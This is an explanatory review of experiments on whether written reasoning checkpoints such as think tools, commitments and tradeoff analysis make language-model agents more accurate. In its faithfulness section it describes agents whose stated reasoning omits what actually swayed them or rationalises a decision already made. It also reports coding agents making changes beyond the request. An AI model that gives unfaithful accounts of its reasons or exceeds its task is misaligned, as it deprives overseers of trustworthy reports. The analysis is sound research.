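# Do written reasoning checkpoints make language-model agents more accurate?

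## What a reasoning checkpoint is and what it could do

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task in repeated steps, calling tools and reading what they return. An airline might use one to handle refund requests. The model reads the customer's message, looks up the booking, checks the fare rules, and then issues or refuses the refund. A reasoning checkpoint is a point at which the prompt, or the software around the model, makes the agent write some specified reasoning before it continues. Developers add checkpoints because they expect the agent to get more tasks right, and often because they also want a record of why it acted. A checkpoint can improve accuracy even if the written reasoning doesn't show why the agent acted.

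The practice dates from 2022. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that large models solve more math word problems when the examples in the prompt spell out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Later that year, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to agents that act in an environment.

### The agent loop

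In ReAct, an agent at step t has a context c_t, which holds everything it has observed and done so far, and it picks an action from a set A. An action such as a Wikipedia search returns an observation, which is added to the context. Yao and colleagues enlarged the set of actions to A ∪ L, where L is all of language, and called an output from L a "thought". A thought returns no observation and changes only the context, which becomes c_{t+1} = (c_t, thought). Every later choice depends on that longer context. For question answering, the model wrote a thought before each action. For longer tasks, such as a text-based household game, the model decided when to write one, and the agents did better with thoughts than without them.

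Current agents still use this loop. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold (the prompts, files and control software around the model) that sends the context to the model at each turn. The model returns reasoning, a visible reply and tool calls, and the scaffold runs the tools and appends the results. A checkpoint can go between any two steps, such as before the first tool call, between a tool result and the next call, or just before an irreversible step. The builder can write it into the system prompt, require it as a field in the output format, or have the control software ask for it in a separate call. A checkpoint can also be a tool. *The "think" tool* (Willison, 2025) reprints Anthropic's definition of one that takes a thought as its only input. The tool, which Willison says "does nothing at all", just appends the thought to a log.

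### Three kinds of checkpoint

Suppose the airline refunds its basic fare only within 24 hours of booking. A customer who booked at 09:10 yesterday wants her money back, and it is now 08:30.

An agent writes a pre-commitment statement before it sees the evidence. The statement gives the strategy the agent will follow or the result it expects, for example, "I will look up the booking time first and refund only if it is less than 24 hours ago. I expect a basic fare."

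In a tradeoff analysis, the agent lists the advantages and drawbacks of each option before choosing. For example, an airline's agent might write that a refund is right if the customer is within the 24-hour window, but can't be reversed. A travel credit is cheap for the airline, but it withholds money the policy may grant her. Passing her to a human colleague would be slow for a routine case.

In self-critique, the agent reviews something it has already produced, such as an answer, a plan or its past steps. For example, after drafting a refusal, the agent might write, "I compared dates and ignored the times. From 09:10 yesterday to 08:30 today is 23 hours 20 minutes. The refusal is wrong."

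### Prompted checkpoints and native reasoning

Many current models are trained to produce reasoning text before they answer, without any such prompt. A checkpoint may repeat work the model has already done in this native reasoning. Docker's *Think Tool* documentation calls a think tool unnecessary for models that reason natively, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide advises builders to give a clear goal and constraints "without prescribing every intermediate step". Anthropic recommended its think tool for long chains of tool calls and for settings with detailed policies, because reasoning in the tool focuses on new information from tool results. But according to Anthropic's *Thinking* documentation, recent Claude models can also reason natively between tool calls, which serves much of the same purpose.

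Providers differ in how much of the native reasoning they show:

- DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* returns the chain of thought in a field of its own, and Zeng and colleagues list Kimi-K3 as another model that exposes its reasoning fully.
- Google returns summaries of Gemini's raw thoughts.
- OpenAI withholds the raw reasoning of its hosted models and supplies a summary on request. Its guide *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* covers the exception, a family of open-weight models whose reasoning anyone can read.
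- Anthropic never returns the raw text. Builders get a summary, which a different model writes, or an empty field, which is the default on its newer models. Several Claude models may also refuse a request to reproduce their internal reasoning in the reply.

When a company hides a model's native reasoning, outside researchers cannot edit or cut it, so experiments of that kind rely on models with open traces. Zeng and colleagues chose Kimi-K3 for their interventions for this reason. It is not known whether their findings hold for Claude or GPT models. A prompted checkpoint, by contrast, appears in the output, where the builder can read it, which is a practical reason to have one even if it does not improve accuracy.

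### Why written text could matter

A language model produces one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The software appends each token to the input and runs the model again on the longer text. Write F(x) for the token that the model outputs after reading the text x. Generation then follows the rule

x_i = x_{i−1} · F(x_{i−1}),

where the dot joins the new token to the end. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, define chain of thought by an equivalent rule in their survey of the theory, and they report that transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, are strictly more powerful with this ability than without it.

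A checkpoint can help because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many computations it can perform one after another before it outputs something. Writing down an intermediate result gets around this limit, because the next pass can start from that result. Once the refund agent has written "23 hours 20 minutes", later passes can compare that figure with 24 hours without deriving it again.

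Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that, without written steps, a transformer of constant depth and constant numerical precision can solve only problems in AC⁰. This narrow class contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve. With T written steps, the transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can, provided its internal vectors grow with the logarithm of the input length. They also trained small transformers on tasks that seem to need long serial computation, such as composing permutations. Shallow models solved these tasks only with written steps.

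How much the model writes matters too. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that the model gains only a little power if the number of steps it writes grows logarithmically with the input length. If the number grows in proportion to the input length, the model gains, under standard conjectures, a clear new ability to recognise every regular language, meaning any pattern that a finite-state machine can check.

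This theory describes what a transformer could compute with suitable weights. It does not establish that a trained agent uses its checkpoint this way. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) acknowledges that generated tokens can supply extra computational steps, but adds that their content may be wrong and that later computation may ignore them. A brief checkpoint also adds little text, perhaps two sentences after ten thousand tokens of bookings and fare rules, so the theory gives weaker grounds for expecting a gain from it than from long native reasoning.

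### Rival accounts of what the text does

Most builders think of a checkpoint as useful computation, and the oldest evidence for this account is a set of controls that Wei and colleagues ran on GSM8K, a collection of math word problems. When they prompted models to write only a row of dots, as long as the equation the problem needed, accuracy stayed near the baseline, so extra tokens alone did not help. Accuracy also stayed near the baseline when models wrote their reasoning after the answer, which counts against the idea that reasoning merely helps the model recall relevant knowledge. Writing only the equation helped on problems of one or two steps but not much on GSM8K. These results are good evidence about arithmetic in 2022 models, but they may not carry over to a refund decision, which involves a lot of reading and very little calculation.

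A checkpoint might instead work as a reminder. The agent may have several pages of policy at the top of its context and twenty tool results below them. Writing "basic fares are refundable only within 24 hours" puts the relevant rule next to the decision, even if the model computes nothing new. Anthropic's advice to use the think tool in policy-heavy settings fits this explanation. If the explanation is correct, a scaffold that pasted in the rule at the right moment should do about as well.

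Perhaps a checkpoint's length or format is what helps, and its words hardly matter. Li and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which a chain-of-thought prompt helped even though its example steps were incorrect. Format may also do harm. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), a small preliminary study, tested an open-weight model on a question to which "drive" was the right answer and "walk" the wrong one. The model committed to the wrong answer in 85% of samples with a bare prompt and in 100% when the prompt demanded a structured answer with an early "Action:" slot. With twenty samples per condition, that is a difference of three answers, which only hints that an early slot can lock in a mistake.

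Another possibility is that checkpoints make agents steadier without improving their judgement. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) compared telling agents at their third step to commit to a reasoning strategy with giving them neutral filler of the same length. Behaviour varied less after the commitment than after the filler, but accuracy did not differ significantly. When the comparison was with agents that received no extra text, even the difference in variability was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. An airline might still want steadier agents, even if their decisions are no better, so that two customers with the same booking get the same reply.

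On the least favourable account, the agent settles on the refund and then writes reasons to justify it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) partly supports this. Agents in that study typically settled on an action around the middle of their reasoning and wrote a substantial part of the text afterwards. But they switched their preferred action six times on average before settling, which suggests that the text is not all rationalisation.

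### Accuracy, causal influence and faithfulness

Some of these accounts are about accuracy, which is whether the agent does the right thing. Others are about causal influence, which is how much changing the written reasoning changes the action that follows, or about faithfulness, which is how closely the stated reasoning matches what produced the decision. The refund agent can have any one of these properties and lack another.

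A written rationale can determine an agent's action and accurately reflect its reason, yet still be wrong. For example, an agent might write "09:10 yesterday to 08:30 today is 25 hours" and therefore refuse a refund the customer is owed. If the figure is corrected to 23 hours 20 minutes, the agent pays the refund.

Now suppose that the agent correctly refunds her, but would have done so even if someone had replaced its note with nonsense, because the booking record alone is enough. The action is correct, but the note didn't influence it. A correct action also doesn't show that the written reasoning is sound. When Yao and colleagues read a sample of correct answers, they found hallucinated reasoning or facts in 6% of those from ReAct and 14% of those from chain of thought alone.

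Reasoning that influences an answer without being faithful is harder to spot. A different customer booked 26 hours ago and mentions that she writes for a newspaper. The agent writes "she missed the limit by very little, so an exception is reasonable" and pays. If that sentence is deleted, the agent refuses, so the sentence influenced the decision. But the agent would never have written it if she hadn't mentioned the newspaper, and its reasoning leaves that out. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) states more generally, and formally, that reasoning can be necessary to the answer and still omit information from the prompt that affected it.

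A checkpoint can also influence many decisions without changing the success rate, if it spoils as many as it repairs. Zeng and colleagues deleted all earlier reasoning from Kimi-K3's context and found a significant shift in the next action in 25.0% of turns on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, and in 37.9% on MCP-Atlas, a set of tool-use tasks. Their test would flag about 5% of turns by chance, so the earlier reasoning clearly had some influence on the next action. We can't tell from the shift alone whether the new actions were worse.

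If an agent decides first and then writes a true account of why, its text is faithful by the definitions above but has no influence on that decision. Several researchers would not call this text faithful. *RFEval* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful only if it is consistent in the position it supports and also has causal influence on the output, and *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) likewise requires the written steps to be causally relevant. This stricter definition suits someone who hopes to steer an agent through its text, because steering works only if the text affects what the agent does. But a single combined verdict doesn't show which requirement failed, and an agent that writes its true reasons too late needs a different repair from one that states false reasons.

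### Which experiment answers which question

| Design | What the experimenters do | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Run the same tasks with and without the checkpoint | Does the agent succeed more often? | Whether content, length or format made the difference |
| Edited reasoning | Cut, corrupt, paraphrase or replace the text, then let the agent continue | Does the text change the action? | Whether the original text gave the real reasons |
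| Forced answering | Stop the reasoning part-way and make the model answer at once | When does the choice stop changing? | Whether the later text affects later steps |
| Planted hint | Add a cue that changes the answer, then look for it in the reasoning | Does the reasoning report a known influence? | Influences that nobody planted |
| Stated against actual behaviour | Compare what the agent wrote it would do with what it did | Does the agent act as it said? | Whether the statement caused the action |
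| Token accounting | Count tokens, time and money | What does the checkpoint cost? | Whether the benefit justifies the cost |

Different edits to the reasoning test different things. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work on Claude models that truncated the reasoning, added mistakes to it and paraphrased it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes between two kinds of test. Cutting the reasoning short or removing steps tests whether the model needs the text, while inserting an error tests whether the text constrains the model even when it is wrong. The refund agent, for example, might work well without its note but still follow a bad one.

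*Understanding LLM Failures* proposes an experiment that would distinguish between several of the rival explanations. The experimenter keeps the task fixed and compares the model's direct answer with its answers after its own reasoning, a correct text from another source, a slightly corrupted text, and an irrelevant text of the same length (a filler control). If the irrelevant text helps as much as the model's own reasoning, length or format probably explains the gain. If changing one figure in the text makes the agent refuse a refund it would otherwise have granted, the agent is acting on the text's content.

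## Success rates when agents reason in writing before acting

An ablation of a reasoning checkpoint should change only whether the agent writes out its reasoning, but it often changes something else too, such as adding rules to the prompt or using a different answer format. Anthropic's test of its think tool, probably the best-known experiment of this kind, has this problem.

### The think tool on customer-service tasks

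Anthropic published the "think" tool in March 2025 and tested it on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tool only logs a thought, so any effect on success rates must come from what the model writes or from the instructions that come with the tool.

The test used the benchmark τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. The agent must follow a written policy and use tools to change bookings or orders. The score is pass^k, the probability that the agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. This is the ordinary success rate at k = 1 and a measure of reliability at k = 5, where one failure in five attempts counts as failure. Extended thinking, in the table below, is Anthropic's name for Claude's native reasoning.

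| Condition | Airline, k = 1 | Airline, k = 5 | Retail, k = 1 | Retail, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (neither) | 0.332 | 0.100 | 0.783 | 0.583 |
| Extended thinking | 0.412 | 0.160 | 0.770 | 0.548 |
| Think tool | 0.404 | 0.100 | 0.812 | 0.626 |
| Think tool and a prompt with examples | 0.584 | 0.340 | not reported | not reported |

These figures come from Anthropic's tables and differ from the headline figures in the text of its post. The text gives 0.570 for the tool with the prompt and 0.370 for the baseline, a relative improvement of 54%. The table gives 0.584 and 0.332, which works out to 76%. Anthropic doesn't explain the discrepancy. The gain is at least 20 percentage points in both sets of figures, but only the table covers all four airline conditions.

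The tool alone accounts for a fairly small part of that gain. It raised airline success by 7.2 points, and the prompt with examples added another 18.0. At k = 5, the airline agent scored 0.100 both with the tool alone and without it. Anthropic's claim that the improvements lasted up to k = 5 therefore holds for the prompted version and for the retail tasks, but not for the tool alone on the airline tasks.

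Princeton's *Benchmark*, a leaderboard page for agents, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. These faults affect every condition, so they needn't favour the think tool, but they leave only 26 tasks without known faults for comparing the conditions. A gain of 7.2 points is between three and four tasks out of 50.

### Thinking or instruction?

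The prompt behind the large gain told Claude to use the tool before it acted or replied based on a tool result. Claude was to list the rules that applied, confirm that it had all the information it needed, verify that its planned action complied with policy, and check the tool results for errors.

Two worked examples followed. In one, a user wants to cancel a flight, and the notes list what to check, which is whether the booking is less than 24 hours old and, if it isn't, the ticket class and insurance. The other calculates baggage fees for three economy tickets with two checked bags each. A regular member gets one free bag per ticket and pays $150 for the three extra bags, while silver and gold members pay nothing. This example also includes the rule that a customer can pay with at most one travel certificate, one credit card and three gift cards.

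Those are the airline's rules, so Anthropic gave the agent more occasions to think, a checklist, and a summary of the policy with some of the arithmetic already done, all in a single step. It reported results for an agent with neither the tool nor the examples, one with the tool, and one with both. It did not report results for an agent with only the examples, so the results don't show how much of the 18-point gain came from thinking. If that agent had scored 0.55, better instructions would account for most of the gain, whereas if it had scored 0.35, the examples would seem to work only when the model has somewhere to apply them.

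Anthropic found that the prompted tool clearly beat extended thinking, but the agent using extended thinking also had not been given the examples that coached the prompted agent on airline policy.

The retail comparison is cleaner because the agent got the tool with no extra prompt, and the gain there was 2.9 points. Anthropic also added a think tool to its setup for SWE-bench, the software-repair benchmark, and measured a small but statistically clear average improvement of 1.6%, based on 30 samples with the tool and 144 without. The tool's description still included some coaching, suggesting that the model brainstorm several ways to fix a bug and assess which would be simplest and most effective.

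Anthropic originally favoured the think tool for policy-heavy work such as the airline tasks. After July 2025, it added a notice to the post recommending extended thinking over the tool "in most cases", because extended thinking has improved and is better integrated. The notice gives no new benchmark figures, so this advice is the vendor's judgement about its newer models and can't replace the missing comparison.

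### Later tests of a think tool

Claude could decide when to use Anthropic's tool. Builders who want a checkpoint usually want to make it compulsory, and *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) tested this by forcing the agent to use a think tool before every step. The tests covered the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench and multi-turn phone tasks from another benchmark, ToolSandbox. Forced thinking did not consistently improve performance. Anthropic also used the retail and airline tasks, so this result is a good reason not to expect much from the tool alone in customer service.

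*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a system of several specialised agents, one of which had a think scratchpad. The system solves puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark in which the solver must infer the rule behind a few examples of transformed grids. Removing the scratchpad lowered the share of puzzles solved within two attempts from 57.50% to 51.75%, and a confidence interval on the difference excluded zero. Even without the scratchpad, the system scored more than 20 points higher than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, which scored 30.00%, so most of its advantage came from dividing up the work and checking answers by running code. It is unclear from this ablation whether the scratchpad helped because it was private or because it held more reasoning.

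### The ReAct ablation

Neither experiment changed the content of the thoughts, but an older series of experiments on ReAct did, using models that are now well out of date. The original ReAct work reported that thoughts raised success from 45% to 71% in AlfWorld, a text-based household game with tasks such as finding a spray bottle and putting it on the toilet. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) examined which part of the method was responsible for the increase.

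A ReAct prompt in AlfWorld contains two solved example games with thoughts placed between the actions. The model imitates them, writing similar thoughts as it plays. Verma and colleagues edited the examples in several ways:

- They moved all the thoughts to the start of each example and removed details the agent couldn't yet know, so that "Now I find a spraybottle (2)" became "Once I find a spraybottle". The agent then planned once and afterwards just acted.
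- They added failed actions to the examples, in one version without comment and in another with a thought explaining the failure, such as that the agent wasn't holding the bottle. They called this hindsight guidance, because it concerns past mistakes and doesn't tell the agent what to do next.
- They replaced the useful thoughts with a placebo, an all-purpose line telling the model to take a deep breath and work step by step.

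*Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), a peer-reviewed version of the same work, added a baseline in which the agent writes no thoughts. The figures below are percentages of games won. The GPT-3.5 models played 134 games, and GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) and Claude Opus played 60.

| Model | No thoughts | ReAct | Thoughts moved to start | Failures shown | Failures explained | Placebo |
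|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 43.3 | 41.6 | 30 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 47 | 44.7 | 41 |
| GPT-4 | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 60 | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| Claude Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50 | 53.3 | 30 | 30 |

The three OpenAI models did better when they wrote a single plan than when they wrote thoughts between actions. GPT-4 did best with no thoughts at all, winning 70.0% of its games but only 26.7% with ReAct. This suggests that a thinking step can lower an agent's success rate as well as waste tokens.

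Bhambri and colleagues conclude that neither the placement nor the content of the thoughts matters much. This fits the results for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which did about as well with the placebo as with real thoughts, but not those for Claude Opus. When the placebo replaced the real thoughts, Opus's success rate fell from 56.6% (34 games won) to 30% (18 games), a drop too large to attribute to chance. Opus also did worse with the placebo than with no thoughts. The content therefore seems to have mattered a good deal for one of the four models, which the paper's abstract doesn't mention.

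Their claim that hindsight guidance improves the GPT models also needs correcting. In the 2024 version, GPT-3.5-Instruct won 44.7% of games with ReAct and 47% with hindsight guidance, which shows the model failures. The 2025 version revises the ReAct figure to 50.7% and leaves the others unchanged, so hindsight guidance no longer helps this model.

Bhambri and colleagues' strongest finding is that success fell to between 0 and 6.6% for every model when both examples came from a different type of household task, although the tasks share most of their actions. They infer that the models were largely copying the examples. GPT-3.5-Instruct also followed a thought with an invalid action 40% of the time, so its written reasoning was often of little use.

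Both papers changed the examples in the prompt, not the agent's own thoughts, so they show what an agent gains from learning a style of thinking, which is slightly different from whether it uses a particular thought. Current agents also depend much less on solved examples. Even so, the newer models did far worse than the original result on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The ReAct paper had reported 40% success there, but none of the newer models exceeded 8% in any condition. Bhambri and colleagues had to draw a new sample of shopping requests, which may explain part of the drop.

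ReflAct, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to improve the agent's thoughts by replacing free-form planning with continual reflection on where the agent stands relative to its goal. *MetaAct* (2026) compares it with ReAct on 60 tasks from SciWorld, a text environment for science experiments, using the same model and settings. ReflAct took 27% fewer steps and earned more partial credit (31.9 against 27.5), but each method completed 3 of the 60 tasks. Attempts usually failed because of one irreversible error, which better reflection didn't prevent. A variant that directly constrained the agent's actions completed 30% of the tasks. ReflAct's published gains come from AlfWorld and a different model, so the SciWorld result doesn't refute them.

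A plan can also steer an agent without making it more successful. *The Default Trap* (2026) gave agents ready-made plans that ranked what to look up first. For one model on retail tasks, the choice of plan shifted the first lookup by 93.3 percentage points. The model's success rate was 80.0% without a plan and 77.8% or 75.6% with one, depending on the plan. Across nine combinations of model and task, the plans changed success rates by between −19.4 and +8.3 points.

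### Naming the options

Anthropic's airline prompt included instructions on which distinctions to draw. Perhaps those instructions are enough without the written analysis. Unlu (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Don't Start What You Can't Finish*, using requests that an agent may or may not be able to carry out.

The test has 32 items, made from eight requests in four versions each. In three of the four versions, or 24 items, something blocks the task. In one set of four, the agent sees a table of quarterly revenue. If asked for net revenue in the second quarter, it should answer. If the request omits the word "net", it should ask whether the user means gross or net. If asked to update the spreadsheet when it has no editing access, it should request access. If the user asks for a fourth-quarter figure, but the table stops at the third quarter and the user allows no other source, it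 should decline.

Unlu gave one frontier model four prompts. With an ordinary helpful-assistant prompt, it chose the right response on 11 of the 24 blocked items and answered 10 of the others anyway. A second prompt named the four possible responses and told the model to pick one, and it got 22 right (91.7%). A longer prompt made the model write down, before choosing, whether the request was clear, whether it had the tools, whether the evidence was sufficient, and whether the budget allowed the task. It again got 22 right. Unlu concludes that the improvement comes from naming the possible responses and that the checklist adds nothing.

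The experiment is too weak to establish this, though it may be true. The model got 22 of 24 items correct with the short prompt, so the checklist could have improved the score by two items at most. The model also answered in a session that already contained the correct labels, which is why Unlu calls the results upper bounds. The ordinary prompt's low score may partly reflect the grading, because a keyword search classified its free-form replies, while the other prompts produced a labelled choice that the software could read directly.

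The result from the remaining prompt is a problem for Unlu's conclusion. That prompt listed the same four responses but also asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100. The model got 14 of the 24 right, because it tended to decline when its confidence was low, even where it should have asked a question or requested access. Naming the categories was therefore not sufficient, and asking for the score apparently led to eight fewer correct answers.

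Unlu also removed parts of the checklist to show that each was necessary. Without the question about tools, the model failed all eight items that called for a request for access. But Unlu had also removed that response from the menu, so the model could not have got them right. This shows that an agent needs the option to request access, but not whether it needs to write about it first.

### Tradeoff analysis on models that already reason

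Most of the models above wrote little or no reasoning unless prompted to. Current models already reason without being prompted, so a checkpoint has to improve on that reasoning.

*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) directly tested the effect of tradeoff analysis by telling coding agents built on six open models to develop several approaches, compare their tradeoffs and implement the best one. All six models produced at least 2.4 times as much reasoning as they did without the instruction. The agents succeeded in 95.2% of the 878 runs with the instruction, compared with 96.5% of baseline runs. Results differed between the two conditions in 39 matched blocks of runs, and the baseline did better in 26 of them.

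The baseline success rate was 96.5%, which left little room for improvement. Because a tradeoff analysis should help most where the choice is hard, the experimenters also examined the hard combinations of task and model. They first found a gain of 4.8 points there, but it shrank to 0.4 on held-out runs. On easy tasks, the instruction lowered success from 98.8% to 96.4%, and the agents made about three times as many changes outside the scope of the request. An agent that has just written out three designs may be inclined to build more than the user asked for.

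*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) offers a hint of the same thing outside coding. It compares agents that could deliberate before acting with agents that had to, in a setting where the agent must hold to a course over many turns despite a temptation. Requiring deliberation raised the odds of failure by 10%. This is a small effect, since an agent that would otherwise fail 20% of the time would fail 21.6% of the time. Among the agents that failed, the share whose stated reason was a weighing of costs and benefits rose from 32.6% to 36.1%, while the share citing impulse or craving fell. The suggested explanation is that deliberating keeps the agent's attention on the temptation.

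More specific instructions have done better. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) tested language models on finding a hidden rule by proposing cases and learning whether they fit. Models, like people, tend to propose cases that confirm their current guess. A prompt to think in opposites raised success in all eleven combinations of model and reasoning mode, including those with native reasoning switched on, and a prompt that gave the model two goals raised it in eight. The instruction to think in opposites may have helped where "compare several approaches" didn't because it targets a specific, known mistake. But considering the opposite is nearly the whole solution to finding a hidden rule, so the result may not extend to an agent processing refunds.

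### Reasoning in parallel

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Second Thought*, added written reasoning at a different point. An agent's reasoning normally stops while a tool runs. Their system uses that gap to start four extra streams of text from the same model, each with its own instruction:

- *Check* looks for assumptions in the latest reasoning that the tool result might overturn.
- *Recall* brings back constraints from earlier in the task.
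- *Rehearse* prepares next steps for likely results.
- *Alternative* proposes other strategies in case the current one fails.

Each stream writes self-contained thoughts of at most 25 words, so the system can cut the stream off at any moment. The system appends the finished thoughts to the tool result when it arrives, so they can influence later actions but not the current one.

The main agents kept their native reasoning on, so the experiment tests whether prompted text adds anything to it. On 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder software-repair benchmark, the agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 48.7% to 52.0%, a gain of five tasks that is not statistically significant. The agent built on Qwen3.6-Plus solved one fewer task, and the one built on MiniMax-M3 solved the same number. The two significant gains came from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, where Qwen3.6-Plus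 rose from 39.3% to 51.7% and MiniMax-M3 from 49.4% to 59.6%. No model changed significantly on customer-service tasks in banking. Sun and colleagues suggest that agents fail there mostly because they retrieve the wrong documents or break policy, while three of the four streams address planning errors.

Sun and colleagues also ran the SWE-Bench Pro tasks with some of the streams removed, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Most single streams did no better than the unmodified agent. *Recall* alone scored 46.0%, below the baseline, yet removing it from the full set caused the largest drop, to 48.0%. Without *Rehearse*, the score stayed at 52.0%, but the main agent wrote about 10% more. They conclude that the streams complement one another, which may be right. But all these scores fall between 69 and 78 solved tasks out of 150, and if the full system's five-task gain could be due to chance, much of the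 ranking among its parts could be too.

Sun and colleagues forced the main agent to continue its own reasoning until it had written at least as much as the four streams would have. In the four settings where this was possible, *Second Thought* scored between 2.2 and 5.6 points higher than this agent. They also tested a version in which the agent waited for all four streams to finish. On SWE-Bench Pro, this version scored 56.7%, compared with 49.3% for the agent that reasoned for longer, and it wrote slightly less. For this model, answering four particular questions seems to have helped more than the same amount of additional reasoning.

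### Where written reasoning helps and where it hurts

Differences between the tasks probably explain some of the disagreement among these experiments. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) combined the results of more than 100 papers on chain-of-thought prompting and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. They found large gains mainly in mathematics and logic and much smaller ones elsewhere. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, models did almost as well without a chain of thought unless the question or the answer contained an equals sign. These tests used single questions, so they are only a guide to how agents behave, but the think tool also helped more on grid puzzles than on retail orders. If the same pattern holds for the refund agent, it should benefit much more from writing down the hours since booking than from writing about whether the customer deserves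 an exception.

Results are similarly split for agents that control a physical or simulated body. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that requiring Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 to think before each action improved their performance on perception and planning tasks, but made it significantly worse on tasks that needed precise movement, such as alignment and navigation.

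Native reasoning doesn't always help either. *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark for tool use under complex constraints, compares models with their thinking mode on and off. Most did better with it on, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 did not. In one case, Claude without thinking adjusted a failed search and found the answer. With thinking on, it changed several search parameters at once, got the combinations wrong and failed. *CCTU* attributes the missing gains to overthinking, but illustrates this with individual cases and doesn't measure how common it is. Gains can also differ between closely related models. In a state-tracking task, *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) found that keeping earlier reasoning in the context raised success by 12.7 points for Qwen3.5-9B and made no clear difference for Qwen3-8B.

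A particular danger for agents is that reasoning replaces action. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes failures that appeared only when the model directing the tools was allowed to think. In some, the model did a calculation in its reasoning, got it wrong, and never called the code tool, which the non-thinking version used correctly. In others, it assumed an answer and searched for confirmation, when a neutral query would have succeeded immediately. It also sometimes concluded that a document was inaccessible and gave up without searching.

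Asking an agent to reason about whether it needs a tool doesn't reliably make it more accurate. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) tested this step and found that it removed some unnecessary calls on easy tasks, but on hard tasks the agents also skipped calls they needed and lost accuracy. Adding a planning stage doesn't reliably help either. In *When Do Tools and Planning Help Large Language Models Think?* (2026), tools improved answers to questions about a database of events, but a configuration that added planning often took much longer without being more accurate.

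## Success rates when agents commit or predict in advance

Two experiments from 2026 tested fairly directly the effect of statements that agents make in advance. In one, agents committed to a strategy partway through a question. In the other, an agent predicted its next program's score before running it. Neither experiment found that the statements made agents more successful.

### Committing to a strategy

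In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta gave a ReAct agent built on Llama-3.1-70B 100 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions usually require facts from more than one document. Half of the sample were yes-or-no comparisons, and the other half needed at least two retrieval steps. The agent could search, retrieve a document or finish with an answer, and it could take at most 25 steps.

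For each question, all three conditions shared the same history through step 3. The standard agent then continued without added text. The commitment agent got an instruction to choose a strategy based on the evidence so far, state it in its next thought and follow it through, with the warning "Do not change strategies or start over". The filler agent got neutral text of the same token length, telling it to carry on as usual and work at its own pace. Each question had ten runs per condition.

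Mehta and Datta measured steadiness with the coefficient of variation (CV) of the number of steps:

CV = s / m,

where m is the mean number of steps across the ten runs of a question and s is their standard deviation. An agent that averages ten steps with a standard deviation of one has a CV of 0.1. Dividing by the mean makes short and long questions comparable. The CV ignores what the agent did in those steps, so they also counted how many different action sequences appeared among the runs of a question, as a share of the runs.

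| Condition | CV of step counts | Share of distinct action sequences | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 0.112 | 0.250 | 0.923 |
| Filler | 0.132 | 0.295 | 0.902 |
| Commitment | 0.095 | 0.223 | 0.908 |

The CV was 28% lower with the commitment instruction than with the filler, but only 15% lower than for the standard agent. Three conditions allow three comparisons, and each could produce a significant result by chance. The Holm correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by three and the next smallest by two. This raises the p-value for the comparison with the filler from 0.001 to 0.003, which is still significant, and for the comparison with the standard agent from 0.044 to 0.088, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

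The two comparisons differ because the filler agent varied more than the standard agent. Commitment's variability was 0.037 lower than filler's but only 0.017 lower than the standard agent's. The remaining 0.020 is the increase with filler, which could be chance (p = 0.071). But the filler may not have been entirely neutral, because it told the agent to take its time, which may have encouraged it to wander. Anyone deciding whether to add the commitment instruction needs the comparison with the standard agent, because the alternative in practice is no added instruction, not filler.

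It is also unclear which part of the instruction had the effect. The agent had to write down a strategy, but the instruction also used a commanding tone and forbade starting over. A ban on restarting might work just as well without a written commitment.

### Why steadier agents were not more accurate

The standard agent was the most accurate, but it got only 15 more answers right per 1,000 runs than the commitment agent. The difference between commitment and filler was not significant (p = 0.32). There was also little room for improvement, because the standard agent already answered 89 of the 100 questions correctly in at least eight runs out of ten. With the commitment instruction, the agent still did so on 88 of those 89 questions, and it still got the four questions wrong that the standard agent had consistently got wrong.

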